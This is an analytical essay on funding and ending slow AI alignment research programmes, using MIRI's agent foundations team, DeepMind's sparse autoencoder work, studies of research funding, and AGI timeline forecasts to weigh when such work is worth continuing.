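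Agent foundations is harder to judge because a theorem is not a prediction about something anyone can observe. Lakatos's work on mathematics suggests a substitute. In *Proofs and Refutations* he followed the history of a formula for solids with flat faces:

corners − edges + faces = 2

For a cube, vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One way to save the formula is to restrict it to solids without holes. It then covers less, and after enough exclusions it would be true only by definition. A more ambitious approach is to look for a law that covers both shapes, and mathematicians found one. Each tunnel through a solid lowers the total by two, as long as no single face has a hole in it.

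A mathematical programme is doing well if awkward cases lead to more general theories, and badly if researchers keep excluding those cases. Agent foundations has done some of both. Its early results on self-trust covered only restricted kinds of agent, but infra-Bayesianism extended learning theory to reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false, so the programme was still producing more general theory in 2020. This test doesn't show whether that theory would ever help anyone align a real AI system.

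Later evidence can also overturn a verdict reached with Lakatos's test. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, compared two research programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in IQ scores. He judged that the one based on environment was degenerating compared with the one based on heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people in many countries scored far higher than their parents or grandparents had. Heredity could not explain a difference between generations of the same population, so the environmental programme moved ahead. Lakatos always accepted that such recoveries were possible, but a funder needs some way to predict them, and his test only describes how a programme is doing now.

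### Adoption and confidence

A funder might instead ask whether other people have taken up the ideas. Autoencoders did best on this test, since the estimated number of people working on them rose in the same year that DeepMind made them a lower priority. Agent foundations did less well, but it had some success. MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a decision-theory paper by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, and two British government bodies have supported Vanessa Kosoy's related agenda. The journal's acceptance is some evidence of the paper's quality, because specialists outside the alignment field thought the argument worth publishing, but it does little to show that the work is useful.

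People may also be slow to adopt an idea. In the discussion under MIRI's January 2024 announcement, a reader argued that conceptual progress rarely looks steady from outside. The reader gave Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples of people who seem to be doing something strange until they present it in a form that suddenly makes sense to everyone else. But plenty of people who do something strange never reach that point, so outsiders' neglect of an idea is weak evidence for or against it.

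Researchers know their own work best, but their confidence also depends on morale, and after years on an idea they have reasons to keep believing in it. MIRI based its judgement of the 2017 push on the fact that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it. That judgement is more credible because it counted against their own favourite project. Soares and Yudkowsky also gave up on agent foundations, but Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant carried on with it after losing their jobs. Another alignment researcher might share the leaders' doubts about the work MIRI had funded and still be hopeful about other theories of agency, such as natural abstractions.

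### Where the tests disagree

| Test | MIRI's 2017 push | Agent foundations | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | Nothing published | Few suitable tasks | Worse than simple probes, but good for exploration |
| Internal measures | Steady progress, then less than expected | New theorems and frameworks | Steady improvement |
| New predictions or more general theory | Nothing published | Some more general theory | Some successes and an important failure |
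| Adoption by others | Impossible while secret | Modest | Wide and growing |
| Researchers' confidence | Mostly lost by 2020 | Divided | Lower at DeepMind |

In early 2025, a funder who looked at adoption and at internal measures such as reconstruction error would have put more money into autoencoders, while one who looked at DeepMind's comparison with probes would have put in less. The comparison deserves more weight because it could easily have favoured either method, whatever the researchers hoped. Reconstruction error was likely to keep falling as long as capable people worked on reducing it, and a technique can spread because it is fashionable or easy for newcomers to start using.

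Outsiders have almost no evidence about whether MIRI's 2017 push failed or was just slow, except its leaders' loss of hope. Even Soares did not know whether the theory was at fault. If the theory was good and MIRI executed it badly, another team could retry it, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the work. DeepMind, by contrast, published its disappointing results, so anyone who doubted them could run their own tests.

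Despite its reasons for secrecy, MIRI could have asked a few trusted outsiders to review the work in confidence. It could also have published a dated forecast for each project, with the details removed, and later reported whether the project succeeded. One employee has said that MIRI's estimates of whether its projects will work seem fairly accurate, and donors could check that claim if they had the estimates.

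### The Howard Hughes study

Medical research funders have faced the same problem for decades. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers thought one of them, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and urged him to drop it. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the mice the technique made possible.

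Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether patient funding produces more discoveries like this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, typically appointed scientists for five years, encouraged them to take risks and let them change projects freely. NIH grants typically lasted three years and paid for a particular project with results specified in advance. The economists compared how output changed over time for 73 scientists whom Hughes had appointed between 1993 and 1995 and for 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from elsewhere, mainly the NIH. They removed people with no good match in the other group, which left 417 scientists, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes scientists.

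Hughes funding raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%, though the margin of error on that last figure runs from about 23% to 215%. The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a funder who compared them after three years would have concluded that patience made no difference.

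The Hughes scientists also failed more often. They published about 35% more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before their appointment. This difference depends on statistical adjustment, because the raw averages were almost identical, at about 3.5 such papers per scientist in each group. But the adjustment is reasonable because it accounts for how badly each scientist's worst earlier paper had done.

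Hughes gave scientists time before holding low output against them. Its first review ended 15.5% of appointments, and scientists who had produced more were no more likely to be renewed. The second review ended 28.3% of the remaining appointments, and by then more productive scientists were much more likely to be renewed.

Azoulay and colleagues could not assign scientists to funders at random, so their results may partly reflect Hughes picking people who were already about to do well. Hughes also gave its scientists more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They were an elite group in a field where experiments give regular feedback, so the findings may not apply to a handful of theorists working on agency. The study also measures success by citations, which are a form of adoption by others, and adoption was the test on which autoencoders looked most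 successful.

The freedom to change projects matters most for the comparison. Hughes wanted its scientists to drop ideas that were not working, and made it easy to do so. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for patience with good researchers than for loyalty to any one programme. A funder who followed the Hughes model in 2024 might have kept MIRI's agent foundations team and let it choose a new subject. MIRI considered redirecting the team but decided against it.

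### "Why not wait a little longer?"

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), saw a problem with any standard that gives a programme time to recover. Lakatos's rules have practical force only if someone sets a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a long advance. But if people may wait, Feyerabend asked, "why not wait a little longer?" He was arguing against fixed rules for science, not for closing programmes, but his question leads to a funder's best argument for stopping. If a programme's supporters can answer every disappointment by asking for more time, nothing can show that they are wrong. They can give the same answer after thirty years as after five, while using money and people that other research could use.

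Lakatos said his job was to appraise programmes, not to tell scientists or funders what to do. He thought researchers could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend objected that a standard that never requires anyone to stop is hardly a standard. His objection matters to funders, who have to decide what to pay for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to it in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend.

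Agreeing on milestones with the researchers before the work begins can make it possible to tell a slow programme from a failed one. Suppose a programme has a 20% chance of being sound, and that a sound programme has a 70% chance of reaching a milestone within five years, while an unsound one has a 10% chance. Reaching the milestone raises the chance that the programme is sound to about 64%, and missing it lowers it to about 8%. Five years without a useful product would, by itself, barely change the estimate. A deadline also prevents the researchers from deciding afterwards that they needed longer, provided both sides have agreed what will happen if they miss it.

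The Howard Hughes study seems to be evidence against this, because NIH grants also specified results in advance and the scientists who relied on them produced fewer important papers. Frequent, detailed milestones could well do harm. The Hughes reviews suggest a better way. They were years apart, and at the first, reviewers mainly checked that the scientist had taken on new and uncertain projects. Scientists typically published 25 or more papers in five years but submitted only the five they thought most important, and defended their work before distinguished outsiders. A milestone for slow theory should likewise specify an important problem and let the researchers choose their methods.

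DeepMind could have made its comparison with simple probes a target at the start of 2024 and perhaps saved months of work on reconstruction error. The Alignment Research Center's public challenge to explain a 432-parameter network would make a good milestone if it had a deadline. For agent foundations, the target might be a theory of self-trust that covers agents seeking the best outcome and not just a good-enough one, or a solution to a problem that the theory was not designed to solve. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar gave theories credit for solving problems of that second kind. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gained support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, because Einstein had not designed the theory to explain it. A proof that a certain kind of theory is impossible should also count as a milestone, since researchers would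 then know to look elsewhere.

When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, it cited its leaders' growing pessimism, not a missed target. An agreed milestone would have given them some evidence that both sides had accepted in advance. It would not have proved who was right about the ideas, because a sound programme can miss a deadline. Capecchi, for example, might have needed five years instead of four. Hughes allows for this by continuing to pay scientists for two years after ending their appointments, so they can look for other support without closing their laboratories. A funder who does the same can stop paying for a programme without being certain that it has failed.

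## What is lost when a research programme stops?

When a research programme stops, its published results survive, but unwritten knowledge, working partnerships and years of serial research time are more at risk. How much is lost depends mainly on what happens to the researchers. When Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, it kept its interpretability team, so the same people took their skills to new projects. The losses are easier to see at MIRI, where the agent foundations researchers lost their jobs when their programme ended.

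### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Papers mostly record what worked. They rarely list failed proofs or explain which assumption the researchers meant to drop next, so a newcomer who has only the papers must work out both again.

Abram Demski's work on self-trust is an example. He studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as its own safety constraints, a subject he calls tiling. In *Understanding Trust*, a Manifund funding request he drafted in December 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of no one else still working on it, apart from some students he was about to take on. Many of the results and ideas were unpublished.

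One of Demski's unpublished ideas concerned updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything. A simple proof shows that such an agent trusts its later self, but only if it can work out in detail what that self will do. People trust a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make, and Demski wanted a proof that covered this kind of trust. He had worked on the problem with Martín Soto the previous summer and believed he was close to a solution. He estimated that he could earn at least $100 an hour in another job. If he had taken one, other people could still have read *Embedded Agency*, but not his unfinished argument.

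Writing such knowledge down takes longer than one might expect, even for someone who wants to do it. Demski recorded the lectures he gave his students in spring 2025 so that others could learn the agenda. By January 2026 he had posted two of them. He wrote that month, in his *Understanding Trust project update*, that he disliked listening to himself and had found the recordings hard to edit.

### Working groups and an institutional home

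A good research partnership is hard to replace. In 2022 Nate Soares wrote that the most original alignment researchers rarely speed one another up, because each follows a different intuition in a different direction. He named Vanessa Kosoy's collaboration with Alex Appel as one of the few exceptions. He had tried several ways of getting highly original researchers to lead research in the same direction, and all had failed. If Soares is right, a funder who breaks up a productive group may not be able to assemble another later.

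MIRI's group partly broke up. Around the time the researchers left, an outsider helping them set up independently reported that they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Demski later wrote that the others who had worked on tiling had moved on to other things, although he still discussed related questions with some of them.

An employer also provides a salary, an office and people who handle the paperwork, all of which Demski had to replace himself. In August 2024 he set up a page on Patreon, a site for regular small donations, hoping that people who valued his work would pay for it directly so he wouldn't have to justify it in grant applications. By December it brought in about $2,000 a month. At that rate, it would provide a sixth of the $144,000 he wanted for the year, which included health insurance for himself and a dependant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $10,000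 but then rejected his full application. Another grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, had not given him a definite answer.

Demski then found a private donor willing to give about $100,000. Working out how to transfer the money took around six months and some lawyers' fees, mostly because of tax. Meanwhile, his office took up half of his bedroom, which he thought made him less productive. From early 2024, when MIRI was deciding the team's future, until mid-2025, he spent part of his time trying to keep or replace his income. He continued his research throughout, so the programme was slowed but not lost.

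Organisations spend time on fundraising too. MIRI expected to devote much of 2026 to it until two large gifts arrived. But an organisation can give this work to someone who isn't a researcher, while a theorist working alone has to stop working on the theory to do it.

### What a funding gap does to a laboratory

One man's experience is weak evidence of how often interruptions do lasting harm. Better evidence comes from American biomedical research, where grants sometimes lapse for reasons unrelated to the work.

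The standard NIH grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, lasts four or five years, and the scientist then applies to renew it. Sometimes the NIH approves the renewal but the money comes late, for instance because Congress has not passed a budget. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) uses spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose money came more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewed grants began on time. It compares how much each group's spending changed over the year before and the year after the old grant expired, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

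When their funding was interrupted, laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant spent up to 96% less than laboratories with uninterrupted funding, and they took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. Over the sixteen months around the gap, they spent roughly half as much, mostly because they paid less to staff. Laboratories with more than one R01 kept their spending steady, although they paid somewhat fewer people.

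Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed laboratory staff through earnings and tax records. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding delay of more than 30 days raised the chance that an employee was later not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. Around half of these additional people seem to have left the country permanently. Affected staff who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued, and trainees had the largest losses. Tham and colleagues found no comparable effect on staff whose laboratory had a second grant.

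The NIH eventually paid for every one of these projects, yet some of the people never came back. Most stayed in work, though, and nobody has shown that the gaps in funding prevented any discoveries. Tham's estimates of the effect on publications were too imprecise to show whether there was one. The delays were also not random, because the NIH may renew the projects it likes best first. This matters less for the results on spending, since a laboratory without money has to cut back however good its research is.

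A theorist needs little equipment and can restart more easily than a laboratory. But a subject with one or two active researchers can disappear if one takes another job, while a laboratory that loses one person in thirty can carry on. The finding about second grants probably applies to both theorists and laboratories. Kosoy's agenda had support from two British government bodies by 2025, so it could survive the loss of either, whereas the agent foundations team had relied on MIRI.

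### Why later money cannot fully buy back lost years

In 2022, Soares used invented numbers to explain why serial time matters. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A two-year delay would leave those four pieces unfinished when AGI arrives, however many people join later.

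Soares argued against alignment research that also speeds up AI, because it advances work that can be done in parallel but leaves less time for work that must be done in sequence. A two-year break in funding does the same damage if it stops the sequential work. The harm depends on how much time there is to spare. The researchers could stop for two years and still finish if AGI were 35 years away, but if it were 15 years away, they would finish too late even without a break. The loss is greatest if the research would otherwise have been completed just in time, and nobody knows whether that is the case.

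Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. Soares argued from the history of mathematics and physics that much of it is. Some advances, such as Einstein's general relativity, seem to need one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns those ideas well enough to see the problem and is young enough to try something different. Soares doubted that any amount of money could fit three rounds of this into five years, if alignment needs that many. One reader, drawing on experience of new academic fields, thought such fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature.

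Money can still recover some of the lost time by paying for more approaches. Suppose each approach would succeed after somewhere between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, and that they are independent. The fastest of them then takes, on average,

10 + 40 / (number of approaches + 1) years

On average, one approach takes 30 years, the fastest of three takes 20, and the fastest of nine takes 14. A funder who waited five years and then paid for three approaches would expect a result after 25 years, sooner than from a single approach started immediately. But each additional approach saves less time, and adding more can't bring the total below ten years. The calculation also assumes that suitable people are available and ready to start, which is less likely if the previous researchers have left.

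In the same argument, Soares wrote that agent foundations deserved far more effort, though he was too pessimistic about its prospects to want everyone to rely on it. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope to keep funding the team. These positions are compatible, because someone who becomes sure that research will finish too late has no reason to protect the serial time it needs.

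### Insurance

A programme with a small chance of success can be worth keeping in case the favourite fails. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a theoretical programme has a 1% chance of doing so independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.9 × 0.99) = 10.9%

Closing the theoretical programme makes sense only if spending its money on the campaign would raise the campaign's chance of success by more than 0.9 percentage points. At the salary Demski asked for, five theorists would cost $720,000 a year, a little under a quarter of what MIRI planned to spend on outreach in 2026. A campaign seems unlikely to gain that much from such an increase. But if the theory's chance of success is only 0.1%, the campaign needs to gain just 0.09 points, which is much more plausible. MIRI's leaders seem to have put the theory's chance closer to this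 lower figure.

Slow research is also less useful as a backup if it would fail for the same reason as the main plan. If governments refuse a halt and AGI arrives within five years, slow theoretical research will come too late, so it is a poor backup for a campaign that fails quickly. It is a better backup for near-term technical work, because methods tuned to today's language models may stop working on a new kind of AI, whereas a theory of agents that does not depend on how the AI is designed might still apply.

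MIRI did not have to provide this insurance itself, as long as somebody did. One reader of the strategy that MIRI announced in January 2024 considered policy work and established research agendas important, but thought the field as a whole should give more support to people developing their own angles on the problem. The reader also worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would discourage anyone from trying.

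### The effect on everyone else

Kosoy believes this discouragement has already happened. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", she wrote, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. She thinks MIRI's extreme pessimism also reduced motivation, because people can reason that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is wrong and ignore what it learned about the problem.

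She thinks MIRI was partly to blame for its own failure. She credits it with important progress but thinks it missed the chance to do much more. She describes it as something of an echo chamber that stayed too close to its founders' ideas, organised its work poorly and, out of hubris, paid too little attention to earlier research. She also accuses it of "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", or choosing problems to suit the tools it already had. Any of these faults could hold back a sound programme, so if she is right, people were wrong to judge the whole subject by MIRI's retreat.

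Kosoy has an interest in the matter because she leads an agenda of this kind. MIRI had also funded her, and she said that she had not felt comfortable criticising it during that time, although it never pressed her to keep quiet. Her claim about MIRI's influence is plausible, and some people do reason this way. A participant in another online discussion wrote that MIRI had stopped funding safety research altogether, and that its leaders' experience should count when others decide which approaches to support. MIRI in fact still funds some alignment research, but the comment shows how people can treat a decision about one team as a judgement on a whole field.

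People may have been discouraged from proposing new ideas even before MIRI closed the team. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* attributed this to MIRI's habit of not publishing its failures. People with unusual ideas assumed that MIRI had already tried something similar and failed, so they were afraid to suggest them. If MIRI had written up what failed and why, they could have checked whether their own ideas were different.

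Nobody has measured how many people gave up slow-maturing research for these reasons. The small theoretical agendas in Arb Research's survey did not visibly shrink after 2024, which is evidence against a mass departure. Kosoy's claim could still be true, because a survey of active researchers leaves out people who never started.

### What survives

Far more of agent foundations survived than the word "eliminated" suggests. Demski obtained funding for both 2025 and 2026. Two of his four students became co-authors of his paper on trust, and the group's weekly meetings continued after the course ended. He then wrote a second paper that dropped the first's unrealistic assumption that self-modification is a special kind of action with known and certain effects. In the second paper, any action might disrupt the agent's own reasoning, just as a robot might drop something on its computer. *Abram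 Demski*, a MATS page for applicants to its training programme, lists him as a mentor and as a research scientist at an organisation called AFFINE, so he again has the support of an institution.

Scott Garrabrant has also continued to publish. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* includes a paper by Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and four others on how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. Some theorists never left MIRI, whose *Team* page still listed Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under research in spring 2026.

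Eisenstat's new theory, condensation, is about how to divide a description of the world into concepts. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he gives the simple example of a bag of dice, each biased in its own way, and a long list of numbers, each the sum of rolls of two of the dice. The biases are hidden, but they explain the patterns in the list. Eisenstat's theorem gives conditions under which any two good ways of organising the same information must reveal nearly the same hidden causes. If something similar holds for the real world, an AI system and a person might arrive at matching concepts without either copying the other.

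Eisenstat regards his present examples of condensation as artificial and wants better ones, but Demski still puts most of his hope in the theory. He thinks it could lead to definitions of agency and alignment that still hold after an AI system has revised its concepts. Other researchers have started to write about condensation too, so the field is still producing new ideas. Most of this progress depends on a handful of people who chose to stay but could have left.

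### Did leaving MIRI help the researchers?

Some people think the agent foundations team was better off without MIRI. An outsider who had drafted an open letter against the closure first argued that the research should be ready in case AI systems became able to speed it up. This person changed sides after deciding that the researchers would be better off controlling their own budget than working for an organisation that was "not hopeful about their work". Another reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter said the researchers might do best under an umbrella organisation that let them explore separately, without trying to agree on a common plan.

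Demski's experience gives this argument some support. He had felt burned out by secretive research at MIRI, where the idea was that something would happen if the team produced a good enough result, though he was never sure what. He also thought secrecy slowed the work because nobody outside could respond to it. After leaving, he held some of his research discussions in public, taught students and published an essay every day in November 2025. Kosoy's reluctance to criticise MIRI while it paid her also supports the argument, since it suggests that theorists who depend on one organisation may keep useful disagreements to themselves.

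But most of these benefits required only openness and the team's control of its own work, which MIRI could have offered without ending their jobs. Independence is also worth much more to a team that already has a new home, and in June 2024 the outsider was still trying to arrange one. If MIRI had paid the team for another year or two, as the Howard Hughes institute does for the scientists it drops, they could have gained the same freedom with much less disruption.

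### The value of the replacement work

How much is lost when a programme stops also depends on what its money and people do next. DeepMind's researchers moved to projects whose results they can measure, and kept their skills and colleagues, so they probably gave up little. MIRI's move from theory to communications is harder to judge. When it advertised for communications staff after the success of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI wrote of a chance to "push through a lot of doors that have cracked open". If even one of those opportunities leads to an international halt, the lost years of theory will have been a small loss by comparison.

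That defence holds only if the campaign needed the resources the theorists were using. MIRI may have worried about paying for both in 2024. But its December 2025 fundraiser and the gifts that followed roughly tripled its reserves, and MIRI said this would let it hire with much more confidence. It could now afford a few theorists without cutting its campaign, so money is no longer a strong reason to go without them.

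## Do short timelines make slow research worthless?

Short timelines make slow research less valuable, but they make it nearly worthless only for someone who is confident that AGI will arrive within two or three years, and only if the research is of no use until it is finished. Forecasts published in 2026 range from about one year to several decades, so people who reason the same way can still reach opposite decisions.

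### The chance of finishing in time

The simplest comparison multiplies the value that a piece of research would have if finished by the chance that it finishes before AGI arrives. Suppose that AI systems give no help with the research, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. If the median forecast is m years, there is a 50% chance that AGI has not arrived after m years, a 25% chance after 2m years, and so on. Research with a payoff lag of L years therefore finishes in time with probability

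2^(−L/m)

With a median timeline of five years, a ten-year agenda has a 25% chance of finishing in time, and a two-year project has a 76% chance. The agenda has to be about three times as valuable to be an equally good bet.

| Median forecast | Ten-year agenda in time | Two-year project in time | How much more the agenda must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1% | 25% | 256 times |
| 2 years | 3% | 50% | 16 times |
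| 5 years | 25% | 76% | 3 times |
| 9 years | 46% | 86% | 1.9 times |
| 24 years | 75% | 94% | 1.3 times |

The required advantage doubles each time the extra lag grows by m years. With the eight-year lag here, it is modest for medians of five years or more and rises very steeply for shorter ones. The median in MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers was nine years. Someone who thinks a theory of agency would do much to solve alignment, while one more evaluation would help a little, can easily accept a ratio of two or three, but hardly anyone could defend a ratio of 256.

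Doubts about whether a slow agenda is sound can matter as much as doubts about whether it will finish in time. If the agenda has a 20% chance of being sound and the quick project has a 60% chance, the agenda needs another threefold advantage to compensate. With a five-year median, the delay already requires an advantage of about threefold, so a sound agenda would have to be worth about nine times as much as a successful quick project.

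### How far apart are the forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047.

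These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the expert forecast implies roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). If that forecast is right, a ten-year programme starting now would very probably finish in time.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At roughly that point, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a halt of the kind MIRI wants would push the dates back.

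Different definitions explain only part of the gap. An automated AI researcher could arrive well before a system that outperforms professionals in every office job, and its arrival may be the more important deadline for alignment. But AI that can automate all white-collar work is about as demanding a standard as the Forecasting Research Institute's, except that the Institute also limits cost and requires a panel to agree. The AI Futures forecasters think such AI could easily arrive within about a year, while the median expert puts it decades away.

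Faster forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

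This is a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, but it does not show that AGI will arrive in 2027. Most of the failed predictions concerned benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Whatever has kept those effects small might also delay a system that outperforms professionals in every office job.

Forecasts also change much faster than research programmes can. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. Only Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In August the most aggressive of the AI Futures forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, he and all his co-authors expected one in 2027. Their biggest reason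 was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This implied an acceleration due to AI that even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance.

A funder who closed a ten-year programme whenever forecasts shortened and reopened it whenever they lengthened would be unlikely to finish it. Giving weight to several forecasts at once is steadier. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a forecast with a median of two years and one with a median of 24. The correct way to combine them is to average the chances of finishing in time, not the medians. The ten-year agenda then has a 39% chance and the two-year project a 72% chance, so the agenda must be worth 1.9 times as much as the project to justify choosing it, the same as with a single median of nine years.

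Almost all of the agenda's chance of success comes from the possibility that AGI is far away. Someone who gives the two-year forecast 90% of the weight needs the agenda to be worth only about five times as much, compared with 16 times for someone who is certain of it. So believing that AGI will probably come soon is a much weaker reason to drop slow research than being certain of it.

Some forecasters with short timelines leave room for a long wait. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If the yearly chance were constant, 60% by the first date would mean about 90% by the second. His group's mathematical model also gave nearly 90%, but he lowered the figure because it felt too confident. His change doubles the chance that a programme finishing in 2035 is in time, from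 about 10% to 20%.

### Uncertain lags and partial results

Uncertainty about how long a research programme will take can raise its chance of finishing before AGI arrives. Suppose a programme is equally likely to take five or fifteen years. With a five-year median for AGI, it has a 50% chance of finishing in time if it takes five years and a 12.5% chance if it takes fifteen, for an average of 31%. A programme certain to take ten years has only a 25% chance, because finishing five years early would raise that chance by more than finishing five years late would lower it.

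This benefit disappears if the researchers are too optimistic. If a programme planned for ten years always takes fifteen, its chance of finishing in time is 12.5%. This mistake also delays slow programmes more, because a 50% overrun adds five years to a ten-year programme but only one year to a two-year project.

Partial results make a larger difference. Suppose the agenda produces four results, one every two and a half years, each worth a quarter of the total. With a five-year median, the expected value rises from 25% to 45%. If each result takes another 18 months to put to use, the figure is 37%. A programme that produces useful partial results can therefore be a reasonable bet even if it will probably never be completed.

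### Wentworth's case for ignoring timelines

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) relied on steady partial progress to argue that timelines hardly affect which alignment research to do. He reasoned that a competent team could take the best existing idea, build it, test it and put it into use in about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas and deeper understanding, through theory or experiments. Decisions about training new researchers depend on a period of about five years. The difference between ten years and a hundred may decide whether humanity survives, but he thought it changed few decisions about what to do now.

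A reader called sudo objected that some valuable research, such as defining agency, probably needs a lot of time to pay off. Sudo compared the choice between slow and near-term research to building self-driving cars. A company that needs an impressive demonstration soon will rely on detailed maps and many special cases, while one that wants a car to drive anywhere will work on better general learning. The two companies do different work from the first day, so telling both to "develop better ideas" doesn't help them choose.

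Wentworth called this a crux. He expected the most important foundational progress to come from solving subproblems that hold back many approaches, so that each solution opens up new options straight away. His research on abstraction began with questions from agent foundations, but he thought it might help interpretability too. He was sceptical of work that does not address a shared obstacle, because it would be useful only if one particular plan succeeded.

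If Wentworth is right, the ten-year lag in the simple model applies only to poorly chosen research. But he gives one example from his own work and little evidence that foundational progress usually happens this way. General relativity, by contrast, had few uses until Einstein finished it. Wentworth's rule also gives theorists a practical test. If they cannot name anyone outside the programme who would benefit from its next result, they are depending on the whole programme finishing in time.

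Wentworth put an 18-month limit on his advice. When he wrote in 2022, most forecasters were confident that AGI was further away than that. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures forecasts of November 2026 now has to treat the limit as a real constraint, and should probably use the best available ideas. But someone who accepts the Forecasting Research Institute's median can still follow his original advice.

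### Will the theory arrive before the design is fixed?

Research finished before AGI arrives may still come too late, because developers need time to use the results. Commenting on Wentworth's post, jacob_cannell pointed out that scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers experimented with aircraft. By then it was too late for a new theorist to have much influence. The commenter thought that if AGI was less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already existed, and it was probably unwise to start a research career that would produce nothing for five years. If AGI was less than five years away, the best plan might be to become an engineer.

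The comparison fits theories of how to build AGI better than theories of how to make it safe, since engineers often add safety measures to a working design. It still suggests that slow theory faces an earlier deadline. If developers need two years to build a new theory into their systems but can use a quick project's results immediately, the ten-year agenda has a lag of twelve years. With a five-year median, it must be worth four times as much as the quick project, not three.

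Another reader, Daniel Paleka, argued that whether AGI arrives within ten years or takes ten to thirty is closely tied to whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's models. This is a problem for quick research because interpretability methods for current networks might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but thought researchers should study that question directly, since the design affects the date more than the reverse. Adam Jermyn replied that the date can also affect the design. If the world lost the ability to make computer chips, for example, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have time to invent more efficient designs.

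Suppose, for example, that the results of a two-year project become obsolete ten years after it ends. The project then helps only if AGI arrives between two and twelve years from now. If the median forecast for AGI is nine years away, the chance of that is 46%, the same as the chance that a ten-year theoretical agenda finishes before AGI arrives. If the median is five years, the chances are 57% for the quick project and 25% for the theoretical agenda. The ten-year figure for obsolescence is invented, and some theories become obsolete too. But quick research loses much of its advantage if AGI is likely to be both distant and unlike today's systems.

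### What if nothing quick can work?

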